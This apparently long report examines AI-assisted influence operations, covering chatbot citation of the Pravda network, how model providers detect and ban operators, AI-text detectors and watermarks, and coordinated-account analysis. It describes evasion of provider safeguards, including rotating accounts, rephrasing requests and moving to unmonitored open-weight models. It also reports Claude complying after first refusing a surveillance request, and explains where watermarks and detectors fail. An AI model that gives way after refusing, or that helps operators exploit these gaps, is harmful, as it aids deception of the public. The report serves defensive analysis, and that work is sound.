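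TikTok could reduce the uncertainty with its internal records, which might show how many people saw Georgescu's videos because of recommendations. Its engineers could then recalculate the ranking without the fake accounts' reactions and count how many of those views disappeared. This would measure how much the fake accounts amplified his videos, but not how many votes he gained as a result. Estimates of the cost of a vote from persuasion trials are little help here, because those trials measured changes of opinion on familiar issues and candidates. A little-known candidate may gain many votes just by becoming known.

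### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Chatbots are a second way to reach people who have never seen an operator's website or account. The main concern is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, but The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the network might be mass-publishing propaganda mainly so that language models absorb and repeat it, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

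A month later, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. It reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from the UK and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8 per cent) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those used the site to support the claim.

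The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get around safeguards, for not publishing all of them, and for counting answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation. In their own test, chatbots cited Pravda sites only in response to narrow questions, taken either from NewsGuard or from very specific Pravda stories, and never in response to questions about well-known false claims.

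Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject may find only propaganda. This explains the pattern well, but the operators may still be partly responsible. By publishing millions of articles, they can become the only source on an obscure claim, whether or not they meant to influence chatbots, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some data voids may be artificial. Lawfare describes how false stories can spread through fringe sites until chatbots find and summarise them.

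Neither figure shows that propaganda has entered a model's training data. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page most likely found it through web search. Researchers could test whether the content came from search or from training data by asking the same questions with web search turned off. The difference matters because a company can remove a website from its search results in a day, but may have to retrain a model to remove what it has learned.

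Both studies are from early 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) says that chatbots and Wikipedia increasingly cite the network, but it gives no new rate. The second study was also small, and its results varied between chatbots. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 per cent of its answers.

Even an accurate rate would apply only to the researchers' questions, and most people ask chatbots about other things. If each of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users asked one question a week, and one question in 10,000 concerned a subject where propaganda fills a data void, ChatGPT would repeat false claims in 4,500 answers a week at a 5 per cent rate and in about 30,000 at NewsGuard's 33 per cent. But the one in 10,000 is invented, and the true share could easily be ten times higher or lower, which would change the total more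 than the difference between the two studies' rates does. Providers could estimate the true share from their records of what people ask.

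## Detecting campaign planning at the model provider

A model provider can sometimes detect an influence operation earlier than platforms, which usually notice one after its material starts circulating. Operators who plan with a chatbot give the provider their target lists, drafts and internal reports while they are still preparing. Anthropic says this often lets it disrupt a campaign before launch. Once a campaign is live, Anthropic relies on public posts, data from other companies and press reports.

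### From a flag to a ban

Providers keep the details of their detection systems private but outline the procedure in their reports. It starts with a lead, which can come from automated systems that search conversations for signs of someone planning a campaign, choosing targets or writing material. Of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report, Anthropic attributes the discovery of two to its "internal detections", five to its investigations and two to outside tips. The first two categories may overlap, but automated systems clearly don't find every operation.

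Investigators then look for related accounts and websites. In one case, about 70 news sites in some 20 languages appeared to be independent local newsrooms, but they all ran on the same hosting setup. Anthropic traced that setup to a single Claude account and to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites also published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on 11 September 2025, which supported the connection.

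Language models also help investigators detect influence operations. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of these operations, told EUvsDisinfo, an EU project against disinformation, that AI has made some analyses of social media accounts roughly 100 times faster. People still verify the results.

The best evidence that an operator used a model's output is a public post with the same text. Operators sometimes make the match easy to find, as in 2024, when a Russian operation that OpenAI called "Bad Grammar" accidentally published ChatGPT's refusal to write a comment in the voice of an invented man. More often, the match is partial. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to material from Russian state media, including a Telegram post and broadcast copy, but couldn't tell how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

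Once investigators are confident, the provider bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its automated detection. It may also share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, with other companies or the authorities. Other companies can send back findings of their own, as Meta did after OpenAI disrupted a scam network in late 2024. Meta investigated related Facebook accounts, traced the scammers to centres in Cambodia and shared its findings with OpenAI, which led to further bans.

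### A tip about Kenya and 29 accounts in Bangladesh

A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation that had Claude write political posts in batches of 50. The tip concerned "recidivist activity", meaning someone OpenAI had already acted against was back on its platform. Anthropic looked for coordinated activity in Kenya and identified an account run by one person.

The operator had apparently used two competing providers, so a ban by one could not have ended the work. Anthropic does not say whether its systems would have caught the account. The systems could easily have missed it, because the operation was small and the same template also produced advertising for shops.

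Anthropic also responded sensibly to the tip by investigating for itself rather than simply copying a ban. If providers banned people on each other's word, an innocent customer could lose access to several services at once because of one company's mistake.

The man in Bangladesh who automated the production of fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and avoid detection. His program generated headlines in about 100 batches, so if he spread them evenly, each account produced only three or four batches. A reviewer would have seen only a brief burst of invented news in any one account, and would have had to look at the accounts together to see a sustained operation.

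Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the people behind the operation to open new ones. It therefore based its detections on how the operation behaves, since a program takes more effort to replace than an account. This may only delay the operators, because they can rewrite their programs.

The bans also did not affect the videos already queued on YouTube, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that carried the operation's output. Only the platforms could remove these videos, so Anthropic gave them its indicators.

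### Honest users with similar requests

Much of what operators ask for is ordinary political work. A campaign consultant may want fifty short posts for volunteers to adapt, or an analysis of voters in each district. A researcher may need invented propaganda to test a detector, and a journalist may need a translation of a leaked influence plan. A model that refused all requests on these topics would fail all of these users. It might hinder operators less, since some already rephrase requests until they look harmless, as the developers of the Malaysian election platform did.

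The consultant and the operator differ in whether they deceive people, and a single request often doesn't show which one is making it. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users asked ChatGPT to extract usernames, remove hyperlinks, format data for worksheets and draw comic strips about electricity prices. Anyone in an office might ask for these things. But the users also requested comments in the voices of invented Americans, code to automate logins on several social networks, and edits to a report about keeping platforms from noticing that their accounts were coordinated. Together, these requests leave little doubt that the users were trying to deceive people.

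Looking across sessions can also protect honest users. A researcher's request for fake comments seems much less suspicious next to months of work on a paper about detecting them. But honest users can also match suspicious patterns. The accounts in OpenAI's report wrote their prompts in Chinese, asked for English text and used VPNs to hide their location. Many students and dissidents do the same. Five people in a campaign office who share a template may look like a network of fake accounts.

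Even an automated check that rarely flags innocent users will flag many of them if the provider has enough users. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 work for influence operations, and the check flags 900 of these operators and one in every 1,000 innocent users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be an operator.

Now suppose investigators examine only flagged users who also show a second suspicious pattern, and that half of the flagged operators show it but only one in 1,000 of the flagged innocent users do. That leaves 450 operators and about 100 innocent people. These numbers are invented, and the second step works this well only if the two patterns are unrelated among innocent users. Political consultants would probably show both patterns quite often, so they could make up a large part of the people wrongly investigated.

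### Privacy and the operators who leave

A provider has to scan everyone's conversations to find a few operators. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and employers, and a journalist may mention a confidential source. Searching for patterns over time treats consultants and journalists more fairly than judging single messages, but it intrudes further on everyone, because the provider must keep records for longer and connect accounts that their owners may have had good reasons to keep apart.

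Sharing information about suspected users adds to the risk. A dissident whom a provider wrongly suspects could lose an account, but would be in far more danger if a hostile government learned of the suspicion. Providers could limit the harm by deleting records quickly, letting staff read conversations only after several independent signs of a campaign, and allowing banned users to appeal. These measures do not remove the conflict between protecting users and detecting campaigns, since investigators cannot connect sessions that the provider has deleted.

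Monitoring is still necessary because refusals are unreliable. In one group of surveillance cases linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude refused a request but complied after further prompting. In another case, it complied across many sessions without any intervention. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards had not worked uniformly.

But a provider can only monitor operators who keep using its models. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the campaign seems to have gone ahead without it. An operator who moves to another provider may be caught through information sharing, as the Kenyan one was. One who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no conversations for any provider to examine. A fall in bans could therefore mean that there are fewer operations or that more have moved elsewhere.

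Some operators still choose monitored services when they have alternatives. OpenAI notes that China's own strategy for such operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally, but the accounts in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why.

### The posts about American data centres

That report also describes a case in which the provider had a stake in the subject of an operation it exposed. It covers two groups of accounts, both probably based in China. The first, which OpenAI named "Data Center Bandwagon", produced comments and comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising ordinary Americans' electricity bills. Fake accounts posted them on X next to links to genuine news stories. OpenAI thinks the operators were probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments.

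The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American trade and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been stolen. OpenAI's models did not appear to have written those claims, so the company relied on public behaviour to make the connection, such as accounts from both sets quoting the same post within a few hours.

OpenAI was therefore investigating an attack on itself and on an industry it depends on. Derek Johnson wrote in CyberScoop's *OpenAI* that the company, which has sought funding for American data centres, "is not a neutral party". The timing also attracted attention because days earlier, according to Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), groups that support AI had blamed China and its allies for a wave of bot-driven messages, while opponents accused the industry of using China as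 a bogeyman.

Critics also objected that much of the covert material was true. OpenAI wrote that the accounts were "claiming" data centres raised prices, but TechSpot's *OpenAI says China ran a covert campaign* (2026) cited a Bloomberg analysis that found increases of up to 267 per cent near the centres. TechSpot added that a sceptic would expect OpenAI to want to present opposition to data centres as a Chinese campaign.

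The wider fear is that such reports discredit real protesters. In *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, Richards (2026) argues that dissent is easier to dismiss once someone has tied it to foreign influence. Richards was writing mainly about an analysis in which another company, Alethea, grouped a few fabrications with a much larger amount of reposted American journalism.

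Events in Utah show that the fear is reasonable. Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre there, accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government. One of them had annual revenue of about $200,000, in line with the previous decade, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). O'Leary later said he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. He made the accusation before OpenAI published its report, but a report on real Chinese accounts can make the next such accusation sound more plausible.

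OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing. It said the operation mattered because it showed which messages Chinese operators were testing, not because it had changed public opinion. Nimmo told reporters that the debate over data centres predated the operation and that OpenAI saw no sign that the operation had influenced it. Both OpenAI and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, compared the case with a 2022 campaign in which fake accounts attacked an Australian company's plan to process rare earths in Texas.

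Publishing is also useful more generally, because defenders can build on a discovery only if somebody shares it. Nimmo recalled that in 2019, when operators began using computer-generated faces as profile pictures, investigators found that the eyes were always in the same place. A colleague used this to build a tool for detecting such faces at scale.

Later evidence supports OpenAI's account of the posts. In August 2026, X announced that, in a Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, it had found 200 that posted about data centres. Darren Linvill of Clemson University searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", an obscure hashtag that also appears in OpenAI's report. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Linvill found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. The shared hashtag suggests that X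 and OpenAI had found parts of the same campaign.

Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's identification of the operators in the same way, because it rests largely on private conversations. OpenAI's interest is more likely to affect which cases it publishes and how it describes them than to lead it to invent a threat, since this report stresses how little the operation achieved. The report does, for example, call AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership". OpenAI could answer some of the criticism by letting independent researchers examine the underlying evidence, with innocent users' data removed.

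Publicity can also make a failed campaign look important. X's announcement received 3.2 million views, far more than the posts it was about. Walker (2026) covered the same 200 accounts under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*, which is unjustified because the accounts lacked an audience.

Opposition to data centres is far larger than anything these accounts could have produced. A Gallup poll found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed building them in their communities. A Harvard/MIT poll put local opposition at 32 per cent, with 40 per cent in favour, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). Even the lower figure represents tens of millions of people. Graphika, which spent a year following the subject on several platforms, told WIRED for *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans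 were leading the online opposition.

Residents who worry about their bills do not become part of an influence operation when fake accounts make the same argument. The operators took that argument from existing news coverage and hid who was repeating it. Linvill could not rule out that China was also secretly paying influencers, but he saw no need for it to, because the people he found discussing data centres were real and held real opinions.

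## Judging whether content is machine-made or manipulative

Platforms, journalists and ordinary readers usually see only a finished post, not the chatbot conversation that may have produced it. They may want to know whether a machine wrote the post and whether somebody is using it to manipulate people, but answering one question does not answer the other.

The employees of the Internet Research Agency typed their deceptive posts themselves. But a genuine disaster victim may use a language model to translate a message, and an AI system can accurately restate an official warning, as Zhou and Zhan (2026) point out in *CrisisFake*. American newspapers also publish a good deal of AI-written text, mostly without telling readers, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025).

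*Beyond speculation* (2025) looked for machine-generated text in several collections of news and social media posts. In one collection with real and fake items, the share of machine-generated text was only slightly higher among the fakes, which suggests that machine writing is a weak sign of deception.

Checking the facts is also not enough to tell whether content is manipulative. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) observe in *When Detection Fails* that the opinions in an astroturfing campaign need not be false, because the deception lies in faking how many people hold them.

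### How text detectors work

Developers train a classifier on texts they know to be human-written or machine-written until it can tell the two apart. The classifier can pick up any regular difference, such as in vocabulary, punctuation or sentence length. Its main weakness is that new language models write differently from the ones whose text it was trained on.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed between 26.5 per cent (social sciences) and 45.2 per cent (health sciences) of AI-rewritten abstracts, and the share depended strongly on which model had rewritten them. Pangram's announcement, quoted in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), reports 99.98 per cent accuracy.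 Both results may be right, because the company's figure is for AI-generated text, not human text that AI has rewritten.

Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. A model gives every possible next word a probability, and machine-written text tends to contain more of the words that models consider likely. One such detector, Fast-DetectGPT, calculates

d = Σ(ℓ − μ) / √Σν

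Here ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of the word that appears, and μ and ν are the mean and variance of that logarithm under the model's predictions at that point. The sums run over every word, and a high *d* suggests that a machine wrote the text.

A model will predict the words of a post about an obscure local quarrel poorly, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Binoculars, a similar detector, allows for this by dividing one model's prediction error on the text by its average error on a second model's predictions for the same text. A low ratio suggests that a machine wrote the text. These methods need labelled examples only to set the threshold. However, they may mistake plain, conventional human writing for machine output, which could be unfair to people writing in a second language.

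A newer option is to ask a capable language model who wrote the text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that such models almost never mistook human writing for AI in 9,687 English documents, although they made more mistakes on recent texts. The documents were fairly long, at about 750 words each, an estimate based on what Pangram would charge to check them.

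With watermarking, the provider puts a hidden pattern into the text while generating it, and a detector looks for that pattern rather than for a typical machine style.

### Accuracy on social media posts

A post of one or two sentences contains very little text for a detector to analyze. Researchers often report accuracy as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a random machine-written post higher than a random human-written one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 is perfect.

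In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) paired real Telegram and Reddit messages in 17 languages with AI imitations and trained new classifiers on them. They then tested the classifiers and several existing detectors on an independent collection of posts by real AI-driven Twitter bots.

| Detector | Imitated posts, one at a time | Real bots, one post at a time | Real bots, each account's posts together |
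|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| OSM-Det, an existing social media classifier | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| One of the new classifiers | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The new classifier's drop from 0.96 to 0.72 is the most important result for single posts, since a platform will rarely have examples from the model an operator is using. Even 0.72 may be too high, because the real bots were several years old and researchers had found them through messages that revealed they were bots.

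Averaging a detector's scores across an account's posts improves detection a great deal, because mistakes on single posts partly cancel out. Twenty posts were enough for an AUC of about 0.97. Averaging doesn't help an honest person whose posts all look machine-written, perhaps because she translates every one with a chatbot. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically.

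On the imitated posts, the best classifier scored 0.92 for messages of up to 50 characters and 0.99 for those over 150. It scored at least 0.93 in 16 languages but only 0.73 in Chinese. Fast-DetectGPT also did worst in Chinese, at 0.57. It scored 0.62 in English and did best in Russian, at 0.75. A single accuracy figure for "multilingual" detection can therefore hide the fact that a detector barely works in one of the languages.

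Zhou and Zhan got much worse results with short English posts about disasters. They tried Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars and language models as judges in 14 configurations, and the AUC ranged from 0.40 to 0.52. When they set the threshold to keep false alarms rare, the best configuration caught 3.6 per cent of the machine-written posts. The judges were fairly small open-weight models, so today's strongest models might do better.

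Training on disaster posts raised OSM-Det's AUC to 0.82, but much of the improvement seems to have come from superficial clues. On the narrower task of separating original human posts from factual AI ones, a simple program using only seven features, such as length, links and hashtags, scored 0.78. When Zhou and Zhan removed these clues, the trained detector's score on the same task fell from 0.73 to 0.59, because it had partly learned how the researchers had assembled their dataset.

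Some short posts contain no evidence of who wrote them. In 7 per cent of Zhou and Zhan's sets, the human post after light proofreading was identical to the AI post written from the same facts, so no detector that uses only the text could tell them apart.

AI-written text is harder to detect in a real campaign than in most tests. Dawkins and colleagues found that a classifier could identify AI-written tweets with up to 99 per cent accuracy when trained on the same model's output, but accuracy fell sharply under more realistic assumptions. People who judged the more difficult tweets were right 54 per cent of the time. Rewriting also weakens detection, whether it is done by an operator trying to hide or an honest author improving a draft.

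### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many human posts when most posts are human. Suppose 2 per cent of a million posts are machine-made, and a detector catches 80 per cent of these with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. It correctly flags 16,000 of the 20,000 machine-made posts, but also flags 9,800 of the 980,000 human ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 16,000 / 25,800, or about 62 per cent.

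Each of the other rows below changes one of these assumptions.

| Assumption | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| 0.2% of posts are machine-made | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% |
| 20% of posts are machine-made | 160,000 | 8,000 | 95% |
| False positive rate is 0.02% | 16,000 | 196 | 99% |
| Detector catches only 3.6% | 720 | 9,800 | 7% |

Pangram's false positive rate of 0.02 per cent was measured on scientific abstracts, and a platform shouldn't expect it on short posts. The 3.6 per cent figure is the best result from the disaster posts. A company that advertises a detector's "accuracy" leaves out essential information if it doesn't say how common machine writing is among the texts the detector will check.

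Precision here refers only to whether a machine wrote the post. If one in 20 machine-made posts came from an influence operation, and the detector caught those at the same rate as other machine-made posts, only 800 of the 25,800 flagged posts, or about 3 per cent, would be part of an operation. A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove about 25,000 others along with those 800.

False positive rates also depend on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and lower-confidence labels.

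Using a second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In a test on 1,000 newspaper articles, Pangram and GPTZero gave different labels to 118. GPTZero labelled as human 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI. A platform that acted only when both detectors labelled a text as AI would have fewer false alarms but miss more machine-written text.

### Watermarks in text

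The simplest text watermark uses a "green list". Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) explains that before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary into green and red lists that look random. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. The lists change constantly, so readers don't notice favoured words, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens.

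In text without the watermark, about a share *p* of the tokens will be green by chance, where *p* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If the text has *T* tokens and *g* of them are green, the test is

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than expected, and the denominator is how much the count typically varies by chance. With *p* = 0.5, a text with 130 green tokens out of 200 has 30 more than expected. The count typically varies by about 7, so *z* is about 4.2. Roughly one in 70,000 unmarked texts of this length would have at least 130 green tokens.

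A post with 20 green tokens out of 30 has a similar share of green tokens to the longer text, but its *z* is only about 1.8. A platform that treated this score as proof would wrongly flag about 49,000 of every million unmarked 30-token posts, because chance alone would produce a count that high in that many. To match the longer text's score, 27 of the 30 tokens would have to be green.

When 65 per cent of the tokens are green and *p* is 0.5, the formula simplifies to *z* = 0.3√*T*. Reaching a *z* of 4 then takes about 178 tokens, or well over 100 English words, which is much longer than most social media posts.

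Providers could favour the green list more strongly to make short texts detectable, but *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, found that this can distort the writing. The formula is also an approximation that overstates how certain a watermark is. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the test's real false positive rate was higher than the theoretical one even at 200 tokens. For 20 green tokens out of 30, the formula gives a false positive chance of 3.4 per cent, while an exact count gives 4.9 per cent.

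Several large providers now use or are introducing text watermarks. Claude's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It chooses between words the model might have used anyway through a kind of knockout tournament, decided by the key and the preceding words, rather than using a green list. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the mark is weak in short passages and in factual ones, where often only one word is right. If Claude only proofreads a text, it may make too few changes for the mark to be detected.

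The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reflects these limits. It exempts very short text, and it accepts that watermarks in ordinary text of more than 200 tokens may be less reliable than those in very long text. The code lets providers restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results could mislead other people. It also treats detection without a mark as too immature to meet the law's standards.

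People without the key can't easily tell whether a watermark is present. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, applied a published test to a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. The first ten versions of the test detected no watermark, and a redesigned version was inconclusive.

### Provenance records and missing marks

Image, audio and video files can carry a record of where they came from. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, which calls them Content Credentials. A camera or an AI tool attaches the record and signs it cryptographically. Software can then check that nobody has altered the record, that it belongs to the file, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

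C2PA (2025) says that credentials are not a cure-all for misinformation, and they don't establish that a picture is presented honestly. A genuine photograph with a valid credential is still misleading if it shows an old flood and someone posts it as yesterday's. The credential might reveal the date, but only if it includes one and the platform preserves the credential. A screenshot of the picture doesn't carry the credential.

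Google DeepMind's SynthID puts an invisible signal into the image, sound or video itself, which may survive a screenshot but holds less information. By May 2026, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos, according to PPC Land. OpenAI uses SynthID with C2PA for images and alone for audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In October, OpenAI extended its provenance work to text in the EU. Anyone can now use Google's detector to check images, video and audio from Google and partners such as OpenAI.

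Checking text for a watermark is more awkward because each provider has its own key. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that a checker currently has to try each provider's detector in turn. Providers that signed the EU code have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a shared solution.

A missing mark is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text. The author may have used an older model, an open-weight model without a watermark or a provider that doesn't mark its output. The text may also be too short, or editing may have weakened the signal. Suppose again that 2 per cent of a million posts are machine-made, half of these come from models with watermarks, and a detector finds the mark in 80 per cent of that half. It finds 8,000 marked posts and leaves 992,000, of which 12,000 are machine-made. The probability that a post without a detected mark is machine-made is therefore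 1.2 per cent, down from 2 per cent before the check. With short posts, it would hardly change. OpenAI's checking tool sensibly gives no verdict when it finds nothing.

Treating unmarked content as suspicious would be a mistake too. The World Privacy Forum warns that the absence of C2PA data can lower trust in content. This could hurt a witness who films a real event on an old phone.

A mark shows that a particular tool probably handled the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* stresses that Claude may not be the original author, since people also use it to translate and summarise. A refugee's own story, translated by Claude, could therefore carry a clear watermark, while propaganda from an operator's private model carries none.

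Marks can also mislead people about who is responsible for a text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the European Commission, found that marks that survive heavy editing are vulnerable to misuse, because someone can change what a text says and leave the provider's mark in place, so that the provider appears to have produced the altered version. Signed records are much harder to forge but easy to remove, and combining the two methods doesn't fully solve the problem.

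### Persuasion techniques and false claims

Some detectors look for rhetorical techniques, such as name-calling or a straw man (attacking a position that the opponent doesn't hold), regardless of who wrote the text. Researchers usually evaluate these detectors with an F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of real cases that the detector finds. F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, so a perfect detector scores 1.

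In *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), detection worked best for techniques that are visible in individual words. The score for loaded language ranged from 0.32 to 0.68 depending on the language, and for name-calling from 0.09 to 0.56. For straw men it was never above 0.06, and for guilt by association it was zero in every language. Recognising a straw man requires knowing what the opponent really said, which is usually not in the text. Guilt by association was rare, with only 22 to 32 examples per language. General-purpose language models with no training for the task did only moderately well at identifying broader persuasion strategies.

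Even if these tools scored better, they would not reliably detect manipulation, because honest campaigners also call their opponents names and use emotional language. A platform that removed posts for loaded language would probably affect angry citizens more than influence operators who write calmly.

Tools that check claims usually compare a post with published fact-checks, or search for evidence and use a language model to judge whether it supports the claim. They work best on claims that fact-checkers have already examined. For a new or obscure claim, the search may return the operator's own websites, which is probably how chatbots came to cite the Pravda network.

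Language models that act as judges can also be biased by style. Zhou and Zhan's trained detector gave AI-written posts different scores after a change in emotional tone, although a machine had written both versions. They warn that language models asked to judge authorship may have the same biases as human readers. A model that judges manipulation could also be politically biased if it rates one side's rhetoric as more natural than the other's. A platform could test for this by swapping the parties' names in otherwise identical posts and comparing the verdicts. It should also measure errors separately for each language and topic, because a good average can hide frequent errors on one group of users' posts.

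None of these tools could tell the nurse's message about the maternity ward from the consultancy's, because the wording is identical. Investigators have to compare the accounts to discover that one client is behind the consultancy's forty supposedly independent residents.

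## Finding accounts that act together

What the consultancy's forty accounts have in common is most likely to expose them. If all forty keep sharing the same obscure articles within minutes of each other, they are probably connected, whereas any two residents might share the same article on the same day by chance. Software can search for such groups without judging whether any single post is false or machine-written.

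### From shared links to suspicious groups

In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues set out a procedure that many later studies follow in some form. It starts with a trace, something accounts leave behind that independent people would rarely have in common. A trace can be a link, near-identical text, a picture, a sequence of hashtags or the times at which accounts post. The investigator then builds a network that connects each account to the traces it has left, leaving out accounts that have posted too little to judge.

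Popular items get less weight, because it means little that two accounts both shared the day's biggest story. The usual method is inverse-frequency weighting. If an account shared a link *f* times, and *n* of the *N* accounts in the data shared that link at all, its weight for that account is

w = f × ln(N / n)

A link that everybody shared has a weight of zero, because ln 1 = 0.

Each account now has a list of weights, one for every link. Cosine similarity compares the lists of two accounts, *a* and *b*:

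similarity = Σ(wₐ × w_b) / (√Σwₐ² × √Σw_b²)

The sums run over all the links. Two accounts with no links in common score 0, and two that shared the same links in the same proportions score 1. Dividing by the square roots prevents very active accounts from looking similar to everyone just because they share many links.

The investigator then sets a threshold and keeps only the most similar pairs of accounts. Pacheco and colleagues kept the top 0.5 or 1 per cent in several case studies. A percentage threshold always returns some pairs, whether or not any accounts are coordinating. If a million pairs have some similarity, for example, the top 0.5 per cent is 5,000 pairs.

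The remaining pairs form clusters. If account A resembles B and B resembles C, all three are in the same cluster, even if A and C have nothing in common. A person therefore has to read what the accounts posted before drawing any conclusion.

Some traces are suspicious enough to flag without a threshold. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts posed as political fundraising campaigns, apparently to collect money from both sides. A single account may change its name for ordinary reasons, but it is hard to think of an innocent reason for a group to rotate usernames.

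### How much overlap chance can explain

If 10,000 accounts each independently share 20 of 1,000 equally popular links, two accounts will have 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 links in common on average.

To have exactly 8 in common, the second account must choose 8 of the first account's 20 links and 12 of the other 980. The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability:

P(8) = C(20, 8) × C(980, 12) / C(1,000, 20) ≈ 0.0000000006

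Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The result is about 6 in 10 billion. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 0.03 pairs should share exactly 8 links by chance. An investigator who found even one such pair could be fairly confident that the overlap was not due to chance.

This calculation fails in practice because some links are always much more popular than others. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 links are big news stories, and that every account takes ten of its links from these and ten from the other 980. Two independent accounts now share about 5.1 links on average, nearly all of them big stories, and the probability that they share exactly 8 rises to about 1.8 per cent. Chance alone would produce roughly 900,000 such pairs, and an investigator using the first calculation would accuse nearly every account.

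Inverse-frequency weighting removes much of this problem. In the example, about 5,000 accounts share each big story and about 100 share each of the other links. Without the weights, two accounts that have exactly 8 links in common have a cosine similarity of 0.4, regardless of which links they are. With the weights, their similarity is 0.02 if all 8 are big stories and 0.78 if all 8 are less popular links.

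An investigator cannot tell from the weights how often chance would produce a score of 0.78. To estimate that, Pacheco and colleagues suggest repeatedly shuffling the connections between accounts and links and recalculating the similarities each time. If the shuffling preserves each account's activity and each link's popularity, a score that almost never appears in the shuffled data is unlikely to be due to chance.

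Accounts that share the same links may still not be coordinating. All these calculations assume that people choose links independently, but two beekeepers who have never met may share the same obscure articles about mites.

### Results on known operations

Twitter used to publish the posts of accounts it had removed for taking part in state-linked operations, and researchers can test their methods on these posts. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used 49 million tweets from operations in six countries and compared the accounts with ordinary users who had posted about the same topics at the same time.

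Keeping only the most similar pairs worked badly. With thresholds from earlier studies, the AUC for telling operation accounts from ordinary ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, depending on the trace. The best possible thresholds raised the range to 0.52 to 0.72, but finding them required already knowing which accounts belonged to an operation. Text similarity did worst in both cases.

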